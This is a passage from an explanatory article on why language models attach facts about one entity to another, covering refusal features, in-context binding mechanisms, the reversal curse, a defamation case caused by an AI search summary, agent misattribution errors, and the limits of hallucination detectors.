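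The researchers then steered the chat version of the model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature raised the refusal rate to nearly 100% for every type of entity, and could even make the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's parameters greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it sometimes made the model invent facts. For example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but the steered model gave false details about him.

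Steering also affected the attention heads that extract answers from the subject's hidden state. These heads normally attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to known entities, and strengthening the known-entity feature increased it. False recognition could therefore contribute to a substitution error both by preventing a refusal and by making the heads extract more from a hidden state that contains another entity's attributes. Ferrando and colleagues did not test the second possibility.

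This was early work, and the researchers discarded every entity that was neither clearly known nor clearly unknown, which removed many of the half-familiar names most relevant here. The steering was also strong, with additions about twice as large as the hidden state. The researchers found similar but weaker effects in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

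In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They built a more readable copy of the model, with features in place of its MLPs, and traced how the features influenced one another. They then tested these connections by changing the features in the original model.

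Outside a conversation, the model completed the prompt "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". It had no information about a Michael Batkin, so this was a guess. When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, the model replied that it was sorry but could find no record of him.

The difference came from a group of "can't answer" features. The conversation format itself activates them, so the model refuses by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen that default. In the Michael Jordan prompt, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, so the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers activated these known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

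The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. The team asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When the team asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, the model replied that it could not confidently name one.

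None of the known-answer features identified earlier were active for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features recovered and the model eventually declined to answer. This supports the explanation that recognising Karpathy's name had switched off the refusal, even though the model did not have the answer.

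The circuit is only part of the mechanism. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan, and most of the successful interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

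### Why the model named that paper

The circuit explains why the model answered, but not why it gave this title. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model made a plausible guess, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is one of the best known in the field. That would be the usual-answer route to a substitution error.

Karpathy's own publications suggest another possibility. He was the lead author of "Large-Scale Video Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks" and a co-author of "ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge". The model's answer shares most of its words with the first title and its opening word with the second. The model could have started with "ImageNet" because of the paper he co-wrote, then continued with the far more common title that begins with the same word. This would be knowledge overshadowing, in which the model has stored the right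 answer but produces a more common one.

This is conjecture, but it could be tested by asking the model for papers by equally familiar deep-learning researchers who had nothing to do with ImageNet. If the model gave the same title for them, the paper would be its default answer for the field. If it gave that title only for Karpathy, his own work would more likely be what prompted it.

Fame alone may not explain why models name the wrong entity. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that about 40% to 70% of the wrong entities models named were more popular than the right ones. If right and wrong answers came from the same pool and popularity made no difference, the figure would be about 50%, so only the upper part of the range suggests a preference for famous answers.

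Hu and colleagues' questions about pairs of scientists give stronger evidence that fame alone does not explain the errors. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but all eight model configurations had a lower error rate on those questions than on the rest. For one GPT configuration, the rate was 8.2% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% otherwise. Models probably have more facts for ruling out a famous scientist. However, these prompts supplied both names, and fame may matter more when a model has to produce the name or title itself, as in the Karpathy example.

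### Models that answer by default

Not all models decline by default. Kazei gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 784 factual questions, including 153 about obscure facts from before the end of its training data. The model got about two-thirds of the obscure questions wrong and declined none of them. All 147 of its refusals concerned events after its training data ended, and nearly every question about such events mentioned a year, so the date seems to have triggered the refusals.

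Kazei also steered the model towards refusal. Nearly all of its wrong answers then began with refusal words such as "As of", but only about 30% ended as refusals, and the rest still gave an answer. Steering the other way turned most refusals into false answers and left correct answers almost unchanged. The direction therefore controlled how a reply began but had little effect on which facts the model could recall.

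A search of the autoencoder's features found several for refusals but none that marked false answers in general. Kazei concludes that this model produces a false answer when it tries to answer as usual but lacks the fact. *HalluSAE* (2026) does link particular features to errors in which one entity replaces another, but features that accompany an error do not necessarily cause it.

Whether a model declines or answers by default probably depends on how developers train it after its initial training. In Kazei's tests, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly, which is closer to Claude 3.5 Haiku's behaviour. Brzezinka's Polish models declined only twice in 2,520 answers, although their hidden states separated famous athletes from the others well. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals. But with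 the same prompt, Gemma-4-12B declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones.

Refusal also depends on the kind of fact the question asks for. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about made-up subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. They separately measured how well a single formula could turn real subjects into the right answers for each relation:

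answer ≈ *W* × subject + *b*

Here the subject and answer are lists of numbers taken from the model, and *W* and *b* stay the same for every subject. The formula worked well for a landmark's country and less well for a company's chief executive. The better it worked, the more often the models answered instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. One model placed the nonexistent Tedoso Hall in the United States.

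Lu and colleagues suggest that such a formula produces a plausible answer for any subject, even one the model has never encountered. If so, asking which country Korvin works in would be riskier than asking her father's name. The evidence is only a correlation across 15 relations. Countries are also easier to guess than chief executives, and the researchers' checks reduce this problem but don't remove it.

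### Concepts that do not exist

Made-up subjects are useful because any description of them is false. Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 of them for *PHANTOMBENCH* by recombining parts of real names. For technical terms, they blended words and replaced half of a real term, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". For events, works and places, they joined a common pattern to a more specific phrase, producing names such as "Methods in Intelligent Human". They kept only names with no exact match in Dolma, OLMo-7B's training text of more than 2 trillion tokens.

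They then asked whether each concept existed, what it was, and when and where it originated or took place. These are the percentages of replies that treated a set of 1,200 invented events, works and places as real:

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 20.4 | 24.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7 | 61.5 | 80.4 |
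| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3 | 28.6 | 36.2 |

GPT-OSS rarely said an invented name was real when asked directly, but it usually gave a location when the question assumed the name was real. Ferrando and colleagues had found features for unknown entities in Gemma 2 9B, but the model still gave a location for about a quarter of the names, so having such features does not ensure that a model declines to answer.

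Larger models were not reliably better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave a location for 36.2% of the invented names, nearly ten times the rate of the 8-billion-parameter model. Some models' low rates may also reflect general caution, because the models that declined most often for invented concepts tended to decline more often for common real ones too.

Jung and Gonen compared these results with those for rare real concepts, which had at most 15 matches in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, refusal rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare concepts, but only 0.322 with those for common ones. Invented concepts are therefore a fairly good guide to how often a model will decline to answer about rare real ones. They are a poorer guide to accuracy, since an answer about a rare real concept may be correct.

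The benchmark gives less evidence about where the false details came from. Asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Gemma 3 placed it in North Tarrytown, New York. Mistral 7B described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport. Qwen 3 8B said that no such crash was well documented, but then described a Delta plane grounded by a derailment near Atlanta, where the airline has its headquarters. All three replies drew on the real airline but described different events, so the details do not seem to come from one famous accident.

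Jung and Gonen also read 64 replies in which models had declined to answer. In 23 of them, the model then made specific claims about related concepts, and 11 of those 23 contained false information. Jung and Gonen did not count how many of the false details were true of a similarly named concept. Replacing "Delta" with another airline would be a simple check of whether Atlanta came from the name.

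Lu and colleagues give a clearer example of a misleading name. When asked which company developed the iISO flash shoe, a mount for attaching a flash to a camera, a model answered Nike. The word "shoe" probably caused the error, though they did not test this by changing the name.

### A famous name and an unknown person

A name the model recognises may belong to someone else. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested this with the names of 995 public figures. They put each name into a short text about an ordinary person, such as someone who had recently joined a community choir, and asked three commercial models to label the person's occupation, age, country and gender using only the text. For comparison, they used the same texts with made-up names matched for region and gender.

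When the text said nothing about these attributes, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often if the text used that person's name than if it used a made-up one. The increase was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 points for country, and it occurred only for figures the model recognised. This is good evidence for the shared-name route, because the texts were otherwise identical. The text did not support these answers, but they were not clearly false, since an actor can also join a choir.

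When the text contradicted what the three models had learned about the famous person, for example by describing someone with that name as a plumber in Winnipeg, all three followed the text. Adding a sentence saying that the person might share a name with a public figure, but was not that figure, also stopped the models from giving the famous person's facts when the text didn't contain the answer.

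## Keeping each attribute with its owner

Each of Wang and Song's texts described one person. If a text describes two, the model has to keep track of which attribute belongs to whom. Researchers call this binding. Suppose a prompt states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. A model that answers "Paris" may be able to name both capitals but still attach France to Bob. This error can occur even when neither person is famous.

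The model has to link Bob to Thailand as it reads the prompt, because its training data contained nothing about this Bob. That link exists only in the hidden states for this prompt, whereas training stored the link between Marie Curie and Warsaw in the model's weights. Researchers know much more about binding within a prompt than about binding in the weights, because they can invent the facts in a prompt and change them one at a time.

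### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives each pair a shared label, which they call a binding identifier. Alice and France get one label, and Bob and Thailand get another. Each label has a version for entities and a version for attributes, and the model adds them to the hidden states:

hidden state of "Bob" ≈ vector for Bob + entity version of label 2

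hidden state of "Thailand" ≈ vector for Thailand + attribute version of label 2

To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute with the matching label.

If this is right, swapping the labels should swap the answers, even though the prompt stays the same. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two labels by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the labels of the two countries inside LLaMA-30B. Accuracy fell from about 99% to 0–3%, as expected if the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the people's labels had the same effect. Swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 97%, and random changes of the same size did almost nothing. These results are strong evidence that the labels control the answer.

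The labels also work outside the task they come from. In a prompt with three people and three countries, labels taken from questions about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the prompt's own labels and 33% for guessing.

When Feng and Steinhardt moved two labels close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the model could no longer tell the two people apart. Binding could fail this way, but the researchers created the similar labels themselves, and ordinary text may rarely produce them. They found these labels, or binding identifiers, in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but a model used a different mechanism on one question-answering task.

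### When position, name and answer disagree

Those prompts contained only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups on nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. They found that models combine three mechanisms to retrieve an answer:

- The *positional* mechanism uses the group's place in the list, such as "the fourth pair".
- The *lexical* mechanism uses the name in the question, as in "whatever goes with Tim".
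- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself.

The model needs the reflexive mechanism because each token can draw only on earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the hidden state of "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, so the model can't find who loves tea by searching for a name marked with "tea". Instead, it stores a pointer back to "Tim" in the hidden state of "tea" and retrieves that pointer from there when it processes the question.

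The three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer, so the researchers had to make them disagree. In one example, the original prompt is that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers ran the model on the second prompt and saved the last token's hidden state just before the model retrieved the answer. They then ran the model on the original prompt and inserted the saved state at the same point.

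| Mechanism | Information from the second prompt | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | Whatever goes with Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | Pie |
| No intervention | None | Tea |

Because all four answers differ, the model's reply shows which mechanism controlled it.

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers. Many of the others came from groups close to the indicated position, so the model seemed to encode position only roughly. In tests on two models with every list length from 3 to 20, the positional mechanism became less reliable in the middle as the list grew. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms, which are more precise, had more influence there.

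Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised this in a formula for the score of each group in the list:

score = a broad peak around the indicated position + a spike at the group named in the question + a spike at the group containing the answer word

For Gemma 2 2B, the formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version of the formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 scored by giving every group the same probability.

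These results suggest that a person in the middle of a long list could receive a neighbour's attribute, even if the neighbour is obscure. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately gave the model conflicting information, whereas the mechanisms support one another in an ordinary prompt. In one follow-up test, the model answered 98% of the questions correctly before the researchers interfered. The risk may be higher in long documents. When the researchers added about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became vaguer, especially in the first half of the list.

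### Binding in the weights

Evidence about binding in the weights is less direct, and some of it comes from a failure called the reversal curse. After learning that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone, a language model often can't name Mary Stone's husband. Wang and Sun conjecture that the reversal curse is a binding problem with two causes (*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, 2025).

A model may represent Mary Stone inconsistently, one way when it reads her name and another when it predicts her name as an answer. If nothing connects the two representations, the model can't use a fact it learned through one when it relies on the other. This could matter for obscure people, whom texts often mention only in passing. If the training data introduced Edda Korvin, the invented soil chemist, only as someone's co-author, a model might name her when asked about the co-author but recall nothing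 when asked about her.

The other proposed cause is entanglement, in which learning about one person also changes the representation of someone with a similar name. Suppose the model learns about two people, *a* and *b*, in the same training step. Let α and β be the patterns of activity that their names produce inside an MLP. Wang and Sun show that, in a simplified layer,

change in *a* = learning rate × [ |α|² × desired change in *a* + (α · β) × desired change in *b* ]

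α · β measures how much the two patterns overlap. If each pattern has length 1 and the overlap is 0.3, then *a* receives its own update plus 30% of the update meant for *b*. In the associative memory described earlier, similar keys caused errors at recall, whereas here the overlap interferes with learning.

Wang and Sun tested their conjecture by training small models on invented facts. When each person had a separate vector instead of a name, the models learned to reverse facts well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The researchers then gave everyone a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and ordinary language models reversed 0.0% of the facts. The facts had the same structure in both tests, so the difficulty came from learning them through names.

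The researchers also built a model that predicts an internal representation of the person instead of the name. It could reverse facts, but it did worse as more people shared each first name and surname. In deeper versions, performance fell almost to zero when 20 people shared each name.

This suggests that similar names interfere with learning, but the evidence comes only from the redesigned model. Ordinary models failed completely, and still failed when Wang and Sun added a memory layer that removed the overlap between names. For those models, inconsistency seems to be the main obstacle. The experiments also measured whether models could reverse a fact, not whether their wrong answers belonged to people with similar names. Counting how often a model named the spouse of someone with the same surname would test substitution more directly.

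### Biographies of people who share a name

When people share a full name, a model can also mix them up while reading about them. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) collected 500 such names from Wikipedia in a dataset called AmbigBio, with an average of 4.6 people or other entities sharing each name. For every name, a search program retrieved five passages of about 100 words and a model wrote a biography from them, so the task tests binding within a prompt.

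Llama-2-13B-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, which combines facts about two men with that name. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the year of death to a man known for American football.

A common measure called FActScore splits a text into simple claims and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. It gave this biography 100%, because it checks each claim separately. Chiang and Lee introduced D-FActScore, which works as follows:

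1. Group the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person.
2. Find the real person who best matches each group.
3. Count only the claims that this person's Wikipedia page supports.

Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models. The last two columns give the average number of people that each text seemed to describe and the number whose facts it actually contained:

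| Model | FActScore (%) | D-FActScore (%) | Apparent people | Actual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-2-13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama-2's biographies almost always seemed to be about one person, but each contained facts about 1.7 people on average. Llama-2 scored higher than Tulu on the old measure but lower on the new one. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. In a larger automated comparison, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored only 0.4 points higher than the 13-billion-parameter version.

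These models are from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. The problem with the older measure still applies to newer models, because any checker that verifies each claim separately can miss a binding error.

Fame had little influence on whom the models wrote about. When the passages covered several people with the same name and the biography covered only one, the model chose the most popular person in 45% to 55% of cases. The passages covered about 2.2 people on average, so a random choice would have given a similar result.

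### The case of Ashley MacIsaac

In December 2025, a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the Cape Breton fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because of a Google AI Overview, an AI-written summary that often appears above search results. MacIsaac said the summary falsely listed convictions for sexual assault, internet luring and other offences, according to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025). Godin reports in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler* that the information was about another person, from Newfoundland.

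Powless (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* that MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026 but dropped the case on 29 July. The lawsuit therefore ended without a ruling on how the error arose.

The system may have retrieved pages about both people and attached the convictions to the wrong one, much as Llama-2 combined the two Dick Hanleys. The direction of the error somewhat supports this explanation. MacIsaac, an award-winning musician, was probably the better known of the two, so an obscure person's attribute seems to have moved to a famous one. Strong associations in the weights would usually move a famous person's attributes to an obscure one. Without the retrieved pages, this explanation remains a guess.

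### Phantom Merge

Agents, which are programs that use a language model to search, call tools and act on the results, routinely handle evidence about several entities at once. Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *Phantom Merge*, studied agents that settle on one entity and then make claims about it that its own evidence doesn't support. Suppose a customer asks for a waterproof jacket, and the agent looks at two jackets and recommends the blue one. The study distinguishes three types of error:

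- *Cross-entity misattribution*: the agent says the blue jacket has four pockets, but it saw that detail in the listing for the red one.
- *Constraint-to-anchor projection*: the agent says the blue jacket is waterproof because the customer asked for that, though the listing doesn't mention it.
- *Anchor-slot fabrication*: the agent gives a price that contradicts the blue jacket's listing and comes from neither the red jacket nor the customer.

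Only cross-entity misattribution is clearly a substitution error, so the overall rates overstate how often agents borrowed another entity's attribute. These are the percentages of runs with at least one error of any type:

| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5 | 5.1 | 27.4 | 26.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 16.5 | 34.0 | 11.7 | 33.0 |
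| Qwen3-32B | 3.1 | 18.6 | 54.1 | 46.8 |

The shopping rates are not comparable with the others, because Zhu and colleagues chose runs that involved several entities, where these errors are more likely. Projections of the customer's request also made up between 63% and 96% of the false claims in the shopping runs, depending on the model.

The telecom results are more relevant to substitution because all of the false claims from Qwen and Llama were cross-entity misattributions. Qwen therefore gave one entity another's attribute in more than half of its runs. Mixtral's false claims were all fabrications. Human annotators labelled the shopping runs, while GPT-5.6 Astra labelled the other three domains and people audited a sample.

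In the enriched shopping sample, between 30% and 56% of the successful runs contained at least one of these errors. A benchmark that checked only whether the agent chose a suitable product would miss them.

### Detecting and correcting the agents' errors

Zhu and colleagues tried to detect the errors from the model's hidden state just before it wrote the value in a claim, such as a price. Their main score is

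risk = log-odds of an error from a probe + log probability of words for the attribute

They trained the probe on labelled claims. For the second part, they used a linear approximation of the model's later layers to estimate how strongly the hidden state pointed towards words for the attribute.

They report the detector's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random error higher than a random correct claim. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. On 274 shopping claims, 156 of them wrong, the combined score reached 0.962, compared with 0.888 for the probe alone. It still reached 0.950 on the 93 claims that did not share a wording template with the training data, so familiar phrasing explains little of the result.

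The combined score worked best on shopping. In the other three domains, the probe alone scored between 0.83 and 0.94. The shopping test compared binding errors only with correct claims, leaving out invented claims that had no identifiable source and contradicted nothing. The researchers note that their signals predict errors but do not show what caused them.

They then built a program that replaced a flagged claim with the value recorded for the chosen entity, or deleted the claim if it found no replacement. In a shopping test, the share of runs with an error fell from 51.4% to 6.2%, and the corrected answers contained about 81% as many claims as the originals. However, the team scored the corrected answers with its own detector and checked only some of them by hand. The detector could easily miss the same errors again, so the true rate may be higher.

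In a related test, the probe flagged 187 of the 274 shopping claims, including about 44 of the 118 correct ones. The program rewrote 57 of the flagged claims and deleted 125. People confirmed that the evidence supported all 57 rewritten claims, which is a better check than the detector's own score. But much of the reduction in errors came from deleting claims.

On telecom tasks, correction largely failed, reducing the share of faulty runs only from 52.4% to 47.6%. Deleting the flagged claims instead reduced it to 1.6% but removed about half of the content. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to cases where the program could not recover a suitable replacement.

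### Why supplied evidence is easier to check

An agent's run leaves a record of what the model saw about each entity. For example, a checker can compare a claim about a blue jacket with the jacket's listing and search the other listings for the source of a wrong value. If the jacket's listing contains the right value, the checker can also correct the claim.

A model that recalls facts from its weights leaves no such record, so a checker has to find an outside source or look for signs of error in the model's hidden states.

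A language model can make mistakes when checking claims even if it has the right evidence. When Zhu and colleagues gave a model the evidence for the chosen entity and asked it to verify the shopping claims, it caught 59% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15% of the correct claims. The checker also has to know which entity each piece of evidence describes. Product numbers can identify the items in a shop, but people with the same name are harder to tell apart. Llama-2 combined the swimmer Dick Hanley with his namesake in football, even though the titles of the Wikipedia passages distinguished them.

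## Whether a borrowed fact can be detected from inside the model

The case for detecting errors from a model's hidden states rests on three premises:

1. A model computes wrong answers differently from right ones.
2. The difference shows in its hidden states.
3. A probe trained on some errors also recognises others.

If all three are true, a probe could flag a false statement about Edda Korvin while the model is writing it. Borrowed facts are hard to detect because the model may recall them in much the same way as true ones.

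### Disagreement between answers

One of the best-known detectors doesn't read hidden states at all. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, uses only the model's answers. A program asks the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures how widely they are spread:

semantic entropy = − the sum over groups of *p* × log *p*

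Here *p* is the share of answers in a group. If the model gives ten different cities in ten answers about Brenda Johnston's birthplace, the entropy is log 10, or about 2.3. If it answers Portland all ten times, the entropy is 0.

Measuring how much a model's answers vary catches a model that gives a different answer each time, but not one that repeats the same false answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples of false answers with high probability and low semantic entropy, although the model had the knowledge to answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) puts such errors in a separate category, where the model has the knowledge to answer correctly but gives a wrong answer to a natural prompt, with certainty above a set threshold. A fact displaced by a more frequent one could produce exactly this pattern, but so could other causes, since the definition doesn't cover where the wrong answer came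 from.

### Errors that depend on the subject

Cheang and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden states can reveal such errors. They argue that these states mainly show whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether what it recalls is true. They took 12,293 facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into unfinished sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They recorded the most probable completion for each from LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

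The attention-blocking test counts a wrong answer as associated if it depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated. Mistral's figures were similar.

The threshold is stricter than the label "unassociated" implies. It is an average, so many correct answers probably fall below it too. An error just below the threshold counts as unassociated even though it depends on the subject about as much as a typical correct answer does.

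The researchers acknowledge that sorting errors by attention also guarantees that associated errors will resemble correct answers in their attention, so they looked at parts of the computation that the sorting had not used. When they disrupted the hidden states of the subject or the last token directly, predictions changed a great deal for both correct answers and associated errors, but much less for unassociated errors.

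They also compared the last token's hidden states across prompts using cosine similarity, which is 1 for states that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. By layer 25 of LLaMA, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, because each subject moved the state in a different direction. For unassociated errors, it was still about 0.5. With little information about the person, the model seems to have relied mostly on the wording of the question.

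This supports the premise that wrong answers are computed differently, but only for unassociated errors. The researchers then trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested them on 200 of each. They also tried simpler signals, including agreement between five sampled answers, which they tested on a separate sample. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
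|---|---|---|
| Last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Subject's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The model gave its associated errors about the same probability as its correct answers, so probability could not be used to tell them apart. The last token's hidden state contained some information, but not enough to detect these errors reliably. At a moderate threshold, detection caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers, compared with 87% and 7.5% for unassociated errors. When the two kinds of error were mixed, the AUROC was about 0.8.

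None of this shows how many of the errors were borrowed, because the researchers did not check whether a wrong father or birthday belonged to someone else. Even their main example, the false claim that Obama was born in Chicago, is not from the dataset, which contains no birthplaces.

### Why obscure people remain difficult

Of LLaMA's answers about the least popular people, 94% were unassociated errors and only 1% were associated errors. A probe scores 0.93 on unassociated errors, so errors about obscure people might seem easy to catch.

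But a detector using only page views, with no access to the model, scored 0.87. Most correct answers were about well-known people and most unassociated errors were about little-known ones, so a detector can do well by recognising fame alone. The hidden states may add little more than that. Checking this would require testing the probe on correct and incorrect answers about equally obscure people.

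Even a good detector can let through more wrong answers than correct ones when nearly every answer is wrong. On the figures above, the model would answer 50 of 1,000 questions about the least popular group correctly and make 940 unassociated errors. A detector that catches 87% of these errors would miss about 125 and let through about 46 correct answers. Nearly three-quarters of the answers without a warning would therefore be wrong. This assumes the detector works as well on obscure people as on the whole test set, which is probably generous.

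### Invented people with telling surnames

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* tests more directly whether a misleading association can hide an error. The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a first name, middle name and surname, and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, subject studied, employer and employer's city. They trained small models on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, with 50 wordings for each.

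Each person received the attribute value assigned to their surname with probability ρ, and a random value otherwise. At ρ = 0 the surname gives no information about the value, and at ρ = 0.9 it nearly always predicts it.

Suppose there are 100 possible cities, and the surname Petrov is linked to Kazan. At ρ = 0, an unfamiliar Petrov is equally likely to come from any of them, so a calibrated model gives each city a probability of about 1%. If the model has memorized a particular Petrov's birthplace, it gives that city a probability close to 100%, and a detector can easily tell the two cases apart. At ρ = 0.9, however, the model should give Kazan a probability of about 90% even for a Petrov who never appeared in its training data, which makes an unfamiliar Petrov look much like a familiar one.

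The researchers changed the middle names of 2,000 people from the training data to create people who did not exist. They asked the models where the real and altered people were born, then tested whether detectors could tell the two groups apart. The detectors used the probabilities of the model's words, its attention patterns, or a linear probe on its hidden states. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and most methods failed at 0.9. As ρ rose, the models also gave the city linked to the surname more often.

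Changing only the middle name leaves two possible sources for the error. An altered Gracie Howell shares a first name and surname with a Gracie Howell in the training data, so the model may have copied her birthplace instead of using the general link between Howell and a city. At high ρ, both would usually give the same city. The researchers also further trained SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, on the invented people. This time the nonexistent people had random new names, and detection failed in the same way. That makes the surname the more likely cause, at least for SmolLM2.

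These experiments also define a hallucination rather broadly. Any answer about an altered person counts as one, because that person does not exist. But if a new *real* person from the same invented population had the same surname, the model's guess would be right about nine times out of ten at ρ = 0.9, so its confidence would be reasonable on average. The harmful errors would concern the remaining tenth, such as a Petrov born in Lisbon, and the model's confidence would not help detect them.

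The wording of a question can act as a trigger, just as a name can. In another experiment, the researchers linked a question's wording to the attribute it asked about. Without the link, perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model's output was under its own predictions, had an AUROC of about 1.0. As the link grew stronger, perplexity failed badly.

### Co-occurrence and confidence in larger models

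The same team then looked for this pattern in four larger models, including GPT-5, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They asked each question ten times and took the most frequent answer. They used Jaccard similarity to measure how often the things named in the question and answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles.

As this similarity rose, the models repeated their answers more consistently and reported higher confidence. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the researchers could test only these two signals because they had no access to the models' hidden states. They tried the full set of detectors on two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. On the 20% of answers with the highest similarity, most detectors did barely better than chance.

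This is useful evidence that the problem extends beyond small artificial models, but it isn't a controlled test, because questions whose answers often appear alongside the things they mention may differ from other questions in many other ways. It is also hard to tell from the similarity which part of the question misled the model. In the Sarita Adve case, which the study attributes to the phrase "computer scientist", her name also had a higher similarity with the ACM (0.0006) than with the American Academy (0.0002).

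### A mathematical argument about confidence

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* also gives a mathematical reason to expect confident errors. In its simplified setting, each input has one of two labels, +1 or −1. In a "correlation region", a visible pattern predicts the label correctly 99% of the time, much as a surname might predict a country. In a "noisy region", labels are assigned by coin flip, so a model can learn them only one at a time.

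Where the pattern points to +1, the average label is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98.

Where the correlation points to −1, the average is −0.98. In the noisy region, the average is 0. A model that learns these averages will predict about 0.98 or −0.98 for a new input in the correlation region and about 0 for one in the noisy region. The detector treats the absolute value of the prediction as confidence and flags the output if that value falls below a threshold between 0 and 0.98.

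The theorem concerns kernel regression, a method that predicts the label of a new input from the labels of similar training examples. What happens depends on how the method treats the examples it has seen:

- If it smooths over individual examples, it learns the pattern but loses the coin-flip facts. The detector then flags facts that were in the training data.
- If it treats almost no two inputs as similar, it memorises everything and has no confidence about new inputs. Detection is easy, but the model can't generalise.
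- If it memorises every example and still generalises well, it remains confident about new inputs in the correlation region. With enough training data, the detector misses them at any threshold below 0.98.

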